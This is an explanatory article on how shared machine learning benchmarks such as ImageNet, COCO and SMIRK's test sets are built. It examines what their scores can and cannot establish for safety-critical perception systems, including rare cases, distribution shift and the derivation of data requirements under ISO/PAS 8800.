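# Shared benchmark datasets for safety-critical machine learning: how they are built and what they can guarantee for rare and unfamiliar cases

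## What a shared benchmark is and what a safety claim needs from it

A shared benchmark is a public dataset with fixed labels, fixed splits and a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine learning systems. These systems are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and says they became popular in the late 1980s. Machine learning is safety-critical when a mistake can injure or kill someone. A car that has to detect pedestrians and an aircraft that has to detect a sign closing a taxiway both rely on a perception system, which turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead".

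The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), reported that public datasets exist for only a few safety-critical applications, and proposed new ones that would state how much harm each situation could cause. Most existing datasets follow a design meant to show which of two methods works better. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use requires other evidence.

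### A pedestrian detector and its scores

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, is a small, open example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and published both the system and the argument for its safety (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). Its pedestrian detector takes a camera image and outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains a pedestrian.

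The detector learns from labelled images. Each label is one line of text giving the object's type and the centre, width and height of its true box. The simulator sets the pedestrian's position, so it writes the labels automatically. With real photographs, people usually have to draw the boxes.

Training data are the images used to adjust the model's parameters. Borg and colleagues used about 80% of their development images for training and the other 27,843 for validation. Validation data help developers make other choices, such as how confident the model must be before its box counts as a detection. Borg and colleagues set this threshold at 0.448, which kept false alarms to about one per thousand images. Developers use test data for neither step, so that the score comes from images that are new to the model. SMIRK's main test set has 139,526 images.

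To score a predicted box, the tester needs a rule for how closely it must match the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the match as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and SMIRK requires at least 0.5. In one image, the model found the pedestrian but drew the box much too large. The IoU was 0.4, so the detection counted as a false alarm, even though braking would have been the right response.

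Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. On the test images, SMIRK drew 134,948 correct boxes and 711 wrong ones, and missed 191 pedestrians. Its recall was therefore 99.86% and its precision 99.48%.

Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians and usually raises more false alarms. To avoid choosing one threshold, the tester can plot precision against recall over all thresholds and take the area under the curve, which is called average precision. When there are several types of object, the mean of their average precisions is the mean average precision, or mAP. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the two usual versions. mAP@50 accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95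 averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards tight boxes. SMIRK detects only pedestrians, so its average precision and mAP are the same, 99.42% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### What every test score takes for granted

A recall of 99.86% describes performance on 139,526 particular images. Treating it as a forecast assumes that the test images are independent draws from the same mix of inputs that the system will meet in use. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that this assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. Its two parts, independence and the same mix of inputs, can fail separately.

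SMIRK shows how the mix of cases in a test affects the score. Borg and colleagues had a second test set of 208,884 images, which engineers from another company used to check the finished model. It included children, whom the developers had deliberately kept out of the earlier data. Recall was 97.90%, with 4,255 misses, compared with 191 on the first set. But 4,045 of those 4,255 misses were more than 80 metres away, beyond the distance for which the developers designed the system, and nearly all of these were children. Within 80 metres, recall was about 99.8% on the first set and 99.9% on the second. The detector was the same in both tests, but adding distant children to the mix lowered its overall recall by two points. Researchers call a difference between the mix in the test and the mix in operation "distribution shift".

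A lack of independence is harder to notice. A camera that takes ten pictures a second of one pedestrian produces ten images but fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because whatever hides the pedestrian in one picture probably hides them in the next. Borg and colleagues kept all frames of a video sequence on the same side of the split between training and validation data, so that near-copies of training images would not inflate the validation score. The frames within a test set are still not independent of each other.

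### Ranking methods and limiting harm

Much of this matters little for ranking. If two detectors are tested on the same images and scored by the same rule, the better one will usually score higher, even when the images are too easy or unlike any real road, because those flaws affect both detectors.

The best-known evidence comes from Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled web photographs, and ran existing models on the new images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models' ranking barely changed. The leading model, whose accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, slipped to third, and AlexNet, an older model, stayed 64th. Hardt concludes in his Max Planck Institute essay that rankings, rather than the scores themselves, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

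Even rankings hold only among models with the same training data, according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) found that when the leading models' scores are close, a new random seed (the arbitrary starting point of a training run) can change which model ranks first. Still, a benchmark is a decent way to compare two detectors trained on the same images if their scores differ by a clear margin.

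A safety claim needs an upper limit on how often a particular harmful failure happens, the tester's confidence in that limit, and the operating domain in which it holds. The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. These can include limits on weather, region, time of day or type of road.

Aviation has long set limits on how often a system may fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a No Entry sign on the ground. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds one in at least 6 of them. Pai calculates that the detector can miss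 the sign in up to one image in ten and still meet the limit.

A recall of 90% would look poor on most leaderboards, but it is enough here if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that they cluster, and the system always detects nine of ten signs but never the tenth, perhaps because of glare. Its recall per image is still 90%, so the benchmark score alone can't distinguish it from a system whose misses are independent. But it now fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai knows that images from one approach are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirement, and insists that the finished system be checked on realistic, dependent images.

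SMIRK has a cluster of this sort. Borg and colleagues also scored the detector on slices, subsets of images that share a chosen attribute. Recall was 78% on the slice of 778 images in which the edge of the frame cuts through the pedestrian's box. Those images were about half a percent of the test set but contained 169 of its 191 misses. They show people entering or leaving the camera's view, and someone stepping into the road from the side has to pass through that zone. A rival detector that found every one of these people but missed 200 others, all far away and in plain view, would have lower recall than SMIRK, yet it may well be the better detector for a braking system.

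Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) object in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that average scores weigh every object equally, though a nearby pedestrian usually matters more than a distant one. The mix of test images can also be unrealistic. About 97% of SMIRK's contain a pedestrian, which is not true of any ordinary drive, so its 711 false alarms cannot be converted into false alarms per hour. Neither problem undermines a comparison between detectors.

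A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking methods without establishing that any of them is safe enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that researchers consider MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, essentially solved now that methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves little room to rank them. Whether the remaining 13 errors in 10,000 are negligible or intolerable depends on the consequences of an error.

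### Three things called edge cases

Engineers use "edge case" and "corner case" for almost anything that troubles a detector, and their definitions conflict. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, cite a scheme that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated driving systems of BMW and Daimler operate exclusively in traffic jams. They define a corner case as an input that has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data, so fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to those data. This definition is useful for building a detector, but what the developers knew beforehand and what they could have done about it matter more for a safety claim. By those criteria, "corner case" covers three different problems.

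Some situations are rare but known. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of wheelchair users, who appear in traffic far less often than people on foot, though every developer knows they exist. A team can list such cases and look for them. It must still decide how many wheelchair users a test needs to contain before detecting all of them is good evidence that the system will detect the next one.

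Many object detection datasets contain no electric scooters. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such data to classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, a label that is a poor guide to how fast the rider will move. Collecting more data before scooters existed would not have prevented this error. Because some situations cannot be foreseen, the developer has to ask how much of the operating domain a dataset leaves out and how to detect new situations once the system is in service.

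Conditions can also change, as when a system gets a new camera or is used in a new city. The pedestrians, cars and situations may all be common and familiar, but after a change of camera, every image differs a little from the ones in the test. This case and the scooter are both called out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that the input is unlike the data the system was trained or tested on. However, the scooter is a problem only in images that contain it, while a new camera can lower performance on all images. For changed conditions, the question is how far performance drops from the original test score.

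### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem that makes rare cases so difficult. Dangerous moments on the road are very uncommon and arise from combinations of many factors, including weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. Almost all the data a car collects therefore contain next to no information about them, and further driving mostly adds more uneventful data.

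*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo picked out 11 rare types of scene from 6.4 million miles of driving, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Together they made up 0.03% of the data. A test set the size of SMIRK's, drawn at random from such driving, would hold about 42 images of them, or about four of each type. Other safety-critical cases are even rarer. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary data often outnumbers safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for imbalanced data handle ratios below a thousand to one. At a million to one, the same test set would most likely contain no safety-critical examples.

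The rarity of dangerous examples makes a model harder to train as well as to test. Training improves a model by averaging small corrections over its examples. If only the dangerous examples carry a useful correction, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that each tenfold drop in the frequency of dangerous examples makes the variance of that average at least ten times larger, compared with learning from the dangerous examples alone.

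The "curse of rarity" gets worse as systems improve, because a safer system leaves fewer failures from which to learn or to estimate a failure rate. Liu and Feng say that proving a vehicle safe by ordinary driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they call impractical. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) opens with the curse of rarity to explain why researchers now create dangerous scenes in simulation. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that standard benchmarks, too, often contain too few examples of the main risks.

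Test designers can include rare cases more often than they occur on the road. Borg and colleagues did something similar with the pedestrians in SMIRK. Half are adult men, who make up 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of deaths in its collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. An enriched test set is better at exposing failures, but its overall score no longer estimates how often the system will fail in use. To recover that estimate, testers have to weight the results by each situation's exposure, meaning how often it occurs per hour or kilometre of real operation. Exposure is hard to measure for the rarest situations.

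## How ImageNet and MS COCO were built and became accepted standards

ImageNet and Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context) are two of the most widely used benchmarks in computer vision. A model tested on ImageNet assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, while a model tested on COCO finds every object of certain kinds in a scene. Their builders wanted to advance object recognition in general and had no particular machine in mind. They needed far more labelled pictures than a small team could produce, so they took shortcuts at every step. These worked, but several excluded pictures that a safety engineer would want to see.

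### From a dictionary to 14 million pictures

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning into sets called synsets ("car" and "automobile" share one) and arranges these sets from general to specific. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, about 50 million in all.

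Using an existing list of nouns settled many questions about categories in advance. WordNet already separates the crane that flies from the crane that lifts loads. But a list of nouns names only kinds of things, so it can include "pedestrian" but has no entry for a pedestrian half hidden by a van at dusk. Categories also go out of date. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that ImageNet has separate classes for laptop and notebook computers, which people no longer distinguish, and a class for the iPod. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the 2,832 categories of people that ImageNet had inherited from WordNet and judged 1,593 of them offensive or too sensitive to use as labels.

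Deng and colleagues looked for pictures by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. An engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, and only about one in ten showed the right thing, so they needed more queries. When WordNet's definition of a synset contained a word from its parent category, they also searched with that word added. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a kind of small dog resembling a greyhound, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average.

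This method finds only what somebody has photographed, uploaded and described in words. About a fifth of the synsets had very few pictures. The web held hardly any of the vespertilian bat, and "two-year-old horse" is difficult to show in a picture. Counting the pictures in each category reveals these gaps, but gaps within a category are harder to see. The queries named objects and never conditions, so pictures of a car in fog, at night or with its front torn off were included only by chance, and nobody recorded how many there were. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that most of the images in the competition version of ImageNet come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them have trouble with pictures from elsewhere.

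Deng and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove the wrong results. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every picture that contained the object. The researchers told workers to include pictures even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

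Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people voted on a random sample of pictures. Deng and colleagues used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to be correctly labelled after a given pattern of votes. With two votes in favour and none against, a "cat" label was 97% likely to be correct, but a "Burmese cat" label only 83%. Workers then voted on the remaining pictures until each one reached a preset level of confidence. A separate group of people later checked a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

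That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the workers answered a narrow question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that workers only confirmed the label set by the search query, without knowing the other classes. The competition version of ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who sees a terrier under the wrong breed's name will probably accept it, so the search engine's mistake stays in the dataset. More than a fifth of the images also contain an object from a second class, which the single label omits.

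The vote probably also made the dataset easier. A picture needed a convincing majority to be included, and people are least likely to agree about an object that is dark, blurred or far away. Leaving out such pictures is sensible for teaching a model what a cat looks like, but a self-driving car's camera will still record such objects, and the car has to respond to them.

### The 1,000 classes of the yearly challenge

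By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). About 49,000 workers in 167 countries had labelled them (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). But researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean a much smaller selection, the 1,000 classes of the annual competition held from 2010 to 2017.

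For the first competition, the organisers drew classes at random from the synsets then available and removed the obscure ones by hand. They also required that no class be a subcategory of another. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, dropping "New Zealand beach", for example, because a beach is hard to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether models could distinguish very similar classes. The list has not changed since.

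About 120 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet challenge are dog breeds, and three are people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. A model that learns only these classes has no label for a pedestrian. Hardt and Recht find the reasons for the exact choice "not entirely clear". They add that dataset builders often follow an intuitive sense of what is technically hard. Telling 120 dog breeds apart is hard, but few safety-critical systems need to do it.

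The final version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has exactly 50 validation images and 100 test images, however common the object is. These equal counts stop a few frequent classes from dominating the score. They also remove all information about how often each object is encountered, so nobody can convert 90% accuracy into a real-world error rate.

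The organisers collected the validation and test images by the original procedure, but up to three years after the training images. Kisel and colleagues found unexpected differences between the two collections. The training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, while the validation images are all kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so they amount to far fewer than 34 independent tests.

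### COCO's everyday scenes

A web search for "bike" mostly returns pictures of bicycles in profile, centered and unobstructed. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, call such pictures iconic. They suspected that existing systems recognized objects fairly well in these pictures but struggled when an object was in the background or behind something else, so they built a dataset of cluttered, ordinary scenes with an outline around every object.

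The MS COCO researchers took candidate categories from PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark with 20 classes, and from a list of frequent words for visible objects. Children aged 4 to 8 added objects they could name around them, indoors and outdoors. The researchers then rated each of the 272 candidates from 1 to 5, considering how common it was, how useful for practical applications and how different from the others. They picked categories with high ratings while keeping a balance between broader groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture. They kept all 20 PASCAL classes for compatibility and dropped any category for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, which left 91 categories.

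The 5,000 rule excludes rare objects by design, even when missing one could do great harm. COCO has no wheelchair class, either because of this rule or because nobody proposed one. Lin and colleagues also left out "stuff", their term for materials without clear edges such as sky, street and grass, so the original release had no label for roads.

They then outlined objects in only 80 of the 91 categories. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because these were too numerous, blenders and hair brushes because they were too scarce, and street signs because they were too ambiguous and difficult to label. Stop signs and traffic lights stayed, as they have their own classes. These were reasonable ways to save labour, but none was based on what a machine on a street needs to recognise.

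The pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, because amateur photographers upload fewer iconic shots. Lin and colleagues also searched for pairs of objects, because "dog" tends to bring up large, centred dogs, while "dog + car" brings up wider scenes that usually contain many other objects. They also searched for objects paired with types of scene, and had workers remove iconic pictures. To limit repetition, they took at most five pictures by the same photographer within a short time. The final collection had 328,000 images.

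Flickr still holds only photos that people thought were worth taking and sharing. Searching for pairs also favours objects in their usual surroundings, so it easily finds a sofa in a living room but not one on a motorway. As with ImageNet, nobody searched for darkness, fog or damage.

Labelling took three stages. First, workers marked which categories each image contained. Asking 91 separate questions per image would have cost too much, so workers went through 11 broader groups, and someone who saw no animals could skip all the animal categories at once. Eight workers looked at each image, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. ImageNet's builders had required a convincing majority, but Lin and colleagues wanted to miss as little as possible and could remove false alarms later. If each worker has an even chance of spotting an object, the chance that all eight miss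 it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. In a trial that compared workers with seven of the researchers, eight workers together found more than any one researcher. This stage took about 20,000 worker hours.

Next, eight workers per image marked each individual object, which took about 10,000 hours. Finally, one worker traced each object's outline, and three to five others judged the result. Tracers first had to pass a training task, which only about a third of workers did. Tracing took more than 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. The three stages total about 85,000 hours, a little above the "over 70,000" that Lin and colleagues report.

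In this last stage, when an image contained a dense crowd of people, workers outlined the first 10 to 15 and marked the rest as a single region, which the scoring rule ignores. This matters for safety because a detector can miss everyone in that region without lowering its score.

The finished COCO dataset has an average of 7.7 labelled objects per image, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet's object detection set and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Searching for everyday scenes made the task harder. Lin and colleagues tested a detector trained on PASCAL images on the 20 classes that PASCAL and COCO share. Its average precision was 29.6% on PASCAL and 16.9% on COCO. The model and the classes were the same, so most of the drop must come from how the two teams found and labelled their images.

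### How researchers came to adopt them

ImageNet and MS COCO became standards because researchers started using them, which the organisers made easy. No authority approved either dataset. PASCAL VOC had set the pattern with a yearly competition that began in 2005, but the idea goes back to American research funding. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA was wary of artificial intelligence because the field had delivered less than promised. Hardt and Recht describe how Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, arranged for shared speech datasets to be created and judged projects by their results on them. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

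More than fifty institutions took part in the ImageNet challenge between 2010 and 2014. For the first challenge, the organisers gave entrants image features and example code so that teams could compete without building everything themselves. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, beat all the other entries by a wide margin. The result made both the network and the benchmark famous, and Hardt and Recht credit it with helping to start the present era of deep learning.

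The result was convincing partly because the entrants didn't have the test labels and had to send their predictions to the organisers' server for scoring. The organisers later released the 2010 labels but have kept those for other years secret. Lin and colleagues also kept COCO's test labels secret and scored predictions on a server. This protection has since weakened for ImageNet. Kisel and colleagues note that researchers now usually report results on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone can download.

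Being free to download for non-commercial use also helped ImageNet become a standard. By contrast, Bill Highleyman's set of 1,800 scanned letters and digits, which Hardt and Recht call the first machine learning benchmark, was distributed by post on punch cards around 1960, and perhaps fewer than twenty copies ever existed.

Many people use ImageNet for pretraining and have no interest in its 1,000 classes. They train a model on it, then adapt the model to another task with a smaller dataset, because the visual features it has learned are useful there too. Yang and colleagues list object detection, image captioning and estimating depth from a single photo among the tasks that have benefited. According to Hardt and Recht, when the competition data enter real applications, it is often through pretraining. ImageNet's gaps can therefore affect a product whose makers never ran the benchmark.

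Reviewers reinforced the habit of using established benchmarks. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, say that researchers need top results on these benchmarks to get published, and that critics see this as a barrier to new ideas. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers create and use datasets, lists Geoffrey Hinton among these critics, although he co-developed AlexNet, which became known for its results on ImageNet. Hardt and Recht recount a similar complaint from before ImageNet existed. At a 1995 conference, Lorenza Saitta attacked a popular collection of shared datasets for letting researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing methods.

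Dataset builders now plan for adoption. In *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026) concluded that influential driving datasets each filled a gap at the right moment. KITTI, from 2012, was the first standardised benchmark recorded on real roads, and nuScenes later added 360-degree sensor coverage and detailed maps. For new datasets, they recommend a hidden test set with a public leaderboard and baseline models that are easy to reproduce. They ran a workshop competition for their own dataset to get people using it quickly. This is good advice for making a dataset a standard, but most of it would work equally well for a dataset that didn't suit any user's vehicle, although they also recommend measures that track the intended application.

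### A few datasets carry most of the research

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use the datasets available to them. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, an online catalogue, and sorted them into 133 tasks such as image classification. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

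Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use. The formula adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets and scales the total. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would score 0.60 if one accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language research. They also found that in most tasks, most papers use datasets made for a different task, and that the dominant datasets come from a few elite institutions.

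Other counts give similar results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the remaining 95%. *DataFinder* (2023), which tagged papers automatically, found that nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI. KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, a medium-sized German city. If the recordings lack some kind of junction, vehicle or weather, a large part of robotics research has not covered it either.

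### Thousands of tests on the same images

When so many people use one test set, its scores could become meaningless. Hardt and Recht calculate how inaccurate they could get. If someone tests a single model on n images that played no part in building it, the measured error rate will typically be off by about 1/√n, which is 0.4 percentage points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With k models, all finished before the first test, the largest of these measurement errors grows only to about √(log k / n), or 1.4 points for 10,000 models.

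In practice, researchers look at earlier scores before they build the next model, and then the worst case is far worse, about √(k/n). For 10,000 models this comes to 45 points. (These formulas leave out constant factors, so only the contrast between them matters.)

Hardt and Recht show with a simple trick how the damage can happen. Someone submits many models that guess at random on a yes-or-no task, keeps those that score above 50%, and has them vote on each image. Each of these models did slightly better than chance on the test images by luck, and voting combines their small advantages. The combined model scores well above chance on the test set but no better than chance on other images.

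Nothing so drastic seems to have happened to ImageNet, since models ranked in almost the same order on the test set Recht and colleagues rebuilt. Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Models tend to get the same images right and wrong, so each new score adds little information about the test set. Researchers also care mainly about beating the current record and rarely publish other results, which limits how much of that information spreads. An organiser can enforce this limit with the Ladder, a method that shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the old record by a set margin.

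These are habits of a research community, and a company that tunes one model against one test set for months doesn't have to follow them. An assessor who wants to know how safe that model is should test it on images its developers have never seen.

### What wide use is evidence of

The case for letting a field settle on a few benchmarks is strong. COCO took more than 70,000 hours of labelling that other laboratories didn't have to repeat. Koch and colleagues point out that sharing this work lets poorer institutions take part, and that a single agreed measure shows quickly whether a new method is an improvement, without waiting for slower checks such as peer review. The gains on ImageNet were also real, since they carried over to the rebuilt ImageNet images.

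All of this supports using these benchmarks to compare methods, but it did not require anyone to check whether the images suit a particular task. Russakovsky and colleagues state that the purpose of their challenge was to estimate what photographs contain, so that people can search and label them automatically. Web photographs are a sensible test of that. Koch and colleagues worry that when a field adopts a benchmark, companies take this as a sign that models will do as well in the world as they do on the test.

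Making a benchmark fairer for comparing methods sometimes makes it less realistic. In the original data for MNIST's handwritten digits, the training examples came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test examples from high school students. Hardt and Recht describe how MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again. This made comparisons between methods cleaner, but researchers could no longer test how well a model trained on one group's handwriting works on the other's.

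Benchmark scores can also stop improving before the task is solved. Schwarzkopf and colleagues describe a driving benchmark on which models map the road from sensor data. Scores have levelled off, but the maps still lack most of the connections a vehicle needs, such as which traffic light governs which lane. Someone who saw only the leaderboard might think the problem was nearly solved.

Checking whether a dataset fits a task requires listing the conditions that matter and counting the images that meet them. ImageNet's labels don't allow this even for a condition as simple as whether an object is only partly in view. PASCAL VOC had marked such objects, but Russakovsky and colleagues chose not to so that they could label more images. Most of the pedestrians that SMIRK missed in its main test were cut off by the edge of the frame. Any ImageNet model could have a similar weakness, and finding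 it would require labelling the images again.

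## Turning a safety requirement into a list of attributes the data must contain

A safety engineer starts from an accident to prevent, works out how often the system can be allowed to fail, and only then decides which pictures to collect. ImageNet's builders, by contrast, started from a list of nouns and took whatever pictures the web had of them. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), Richard Hawkins of the University of York works through the safety engineer's procedure for a stop-sign detector on a self-driving car in Britain. BSI, the British standards body, published his example to show manufacturers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. He simplified it for teaching, but it is complete enough to show the difficulties.

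### From missed signs to a required score

The first number is how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins doesn't specify it, so this example uses an invented value of one miss per 10,000 miles. If the car passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it passes 500 for every permitted miss, so it may miss at most one sign in 500. On roads with ten times as many stop signs, the limit would be one in 5,000. Engineers therefore need to know how often the car will encounter stop signs before they can set a requirement.

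The detector examines every frame of the video, so it has many chances to find each sign. Engineers therefore decide in how many frames it must detect the sign before the car acts. They also calculate how far from the sign the car must start braking, assuming top speed and a bad road surface. Hawkins uses considerations like these to derive his main requirement, that the detector must find stop signs, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and the error in the sign's position, which may be at most 1.2 metres.

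At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera taking 25 frames a second records about 150 frames in that time, and the detector may miss seven or eight of them. These misses are harmless if they are scattered, but not if they all fall on the same few signs, as could happen with Pai's taxiway signs.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that developers can train and test against, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector can meet this requirement without meeting the original ones. One that finds only 90% of the signs and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as the 95% rule permits. However, Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements.

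### Six attributes and 74,304 cells

The detector must also maintain its score of 0.90 when conditions vary. Hawkins lists six attributes, based on the operating domain and on what tends to make this kind of model perform worse.

| Attribute | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
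| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Five data requirements follow. The images must be representative of what the car's camera records (DR1) and show only signs found on UK roads (DR2). Every bounding box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3). Each sign in the British traffic regulations must have the same number of images (DR4), and the dataset must include images of each viable combination of the levels in the table (DR5).

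DR5 is more demanding than it looks, because its levels combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. Hawkins wants the conditions represented for every class of sign, and his dataset has 43 classes, which brings the total to 74,304 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so even if they were spread evenly, about three in ten combinations would have no image.

Some of these combinations never or hardly ever occur. Dense fog, for instance, rarely coincides with sharp glare from a low sun. Hawkins doesn't list the viable combinations, but if half were excluded, 37,152 would remain, with an average of 1.4 images each. One image per combination shows only that the condition is present in the data, and can't distinguish a detector that succeeds nine times in ten from one that succeeds six times in ten.

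Engineers can settle for combinatorial coverage, for example by making sure that every pair of levels from different attributes appears in at least one image. This takes far fewer images but can leave out combinations of three, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which Hawkins gives as an example of an especially difficult case.

Some of the level names are also ambiguous. Two people can measure "50% hidden" and agree on it, but "high" rain needs a definition, such as millimetres per hour or how far the camera can see. Without one, a developer can satisfy DR5 with fairly light rain.

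### German images for British roads

Hawkins says his images come from roads in Germany but does not say who collected them. They are probably from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset of 51,840 images in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012, *Man vs. Computer*). Another reason to think so is that Hawkins checks his detector in fog with a tool called DeepCert and names the chosen model "3b", and Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, tested a model 3B on part of the same benchmark.

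This remains an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that the benchmark's images are small patches, each cropped around one sign, while a detector has to find signs in a whole scene. A related dataset has whole scenes, but only 900 of them, according to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*.

If the inference is right, the 52,000 images offer much less variety than their number suggests. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video and kept 30 images of each physical sign, which makes 1,728 signs. Hawkins's table happens to have the same number of combinations, so each would have one physical sign on average, even before the signs are divided among 43 classes. All the driving took place in daytime, so the "dark" level would be almost empty.

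Stallkamp and colleagues, who started with 70 classes, also discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and then every class with fewer than nine signs left. Keeping the same number of images per sign was sensible because a slow car takes hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which would have given too much weight to signs on slow roads. But at 25 frames a second, a sign with fewer than 30 images was in view for less than 1.2 seconds. This procedure could therefore remove a stop sign that appears late from behind a parked lorry, which is the kind of case Hawkins's 80-metre rule exists for.

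To meet DR2, Hawkins removes German signs that don't apply in Britain. The remaining images may be suitable, but the dataset still lacks British signs that the German benchmark never contained. The speed limits that Paterson and colleagues took from the benchmark are 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120, which leaves out the common British limit of 40. Designs differ as well, and *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) found no earlier systematic study of how a sign's design affects a machine's ability to read it. A stop sign looks much the same in Britain and Germany, so using German images is more defensible for that class than for most others. Even so, a British stop sign usually stands on the other side of the road, in front of different buildings and among different signs.

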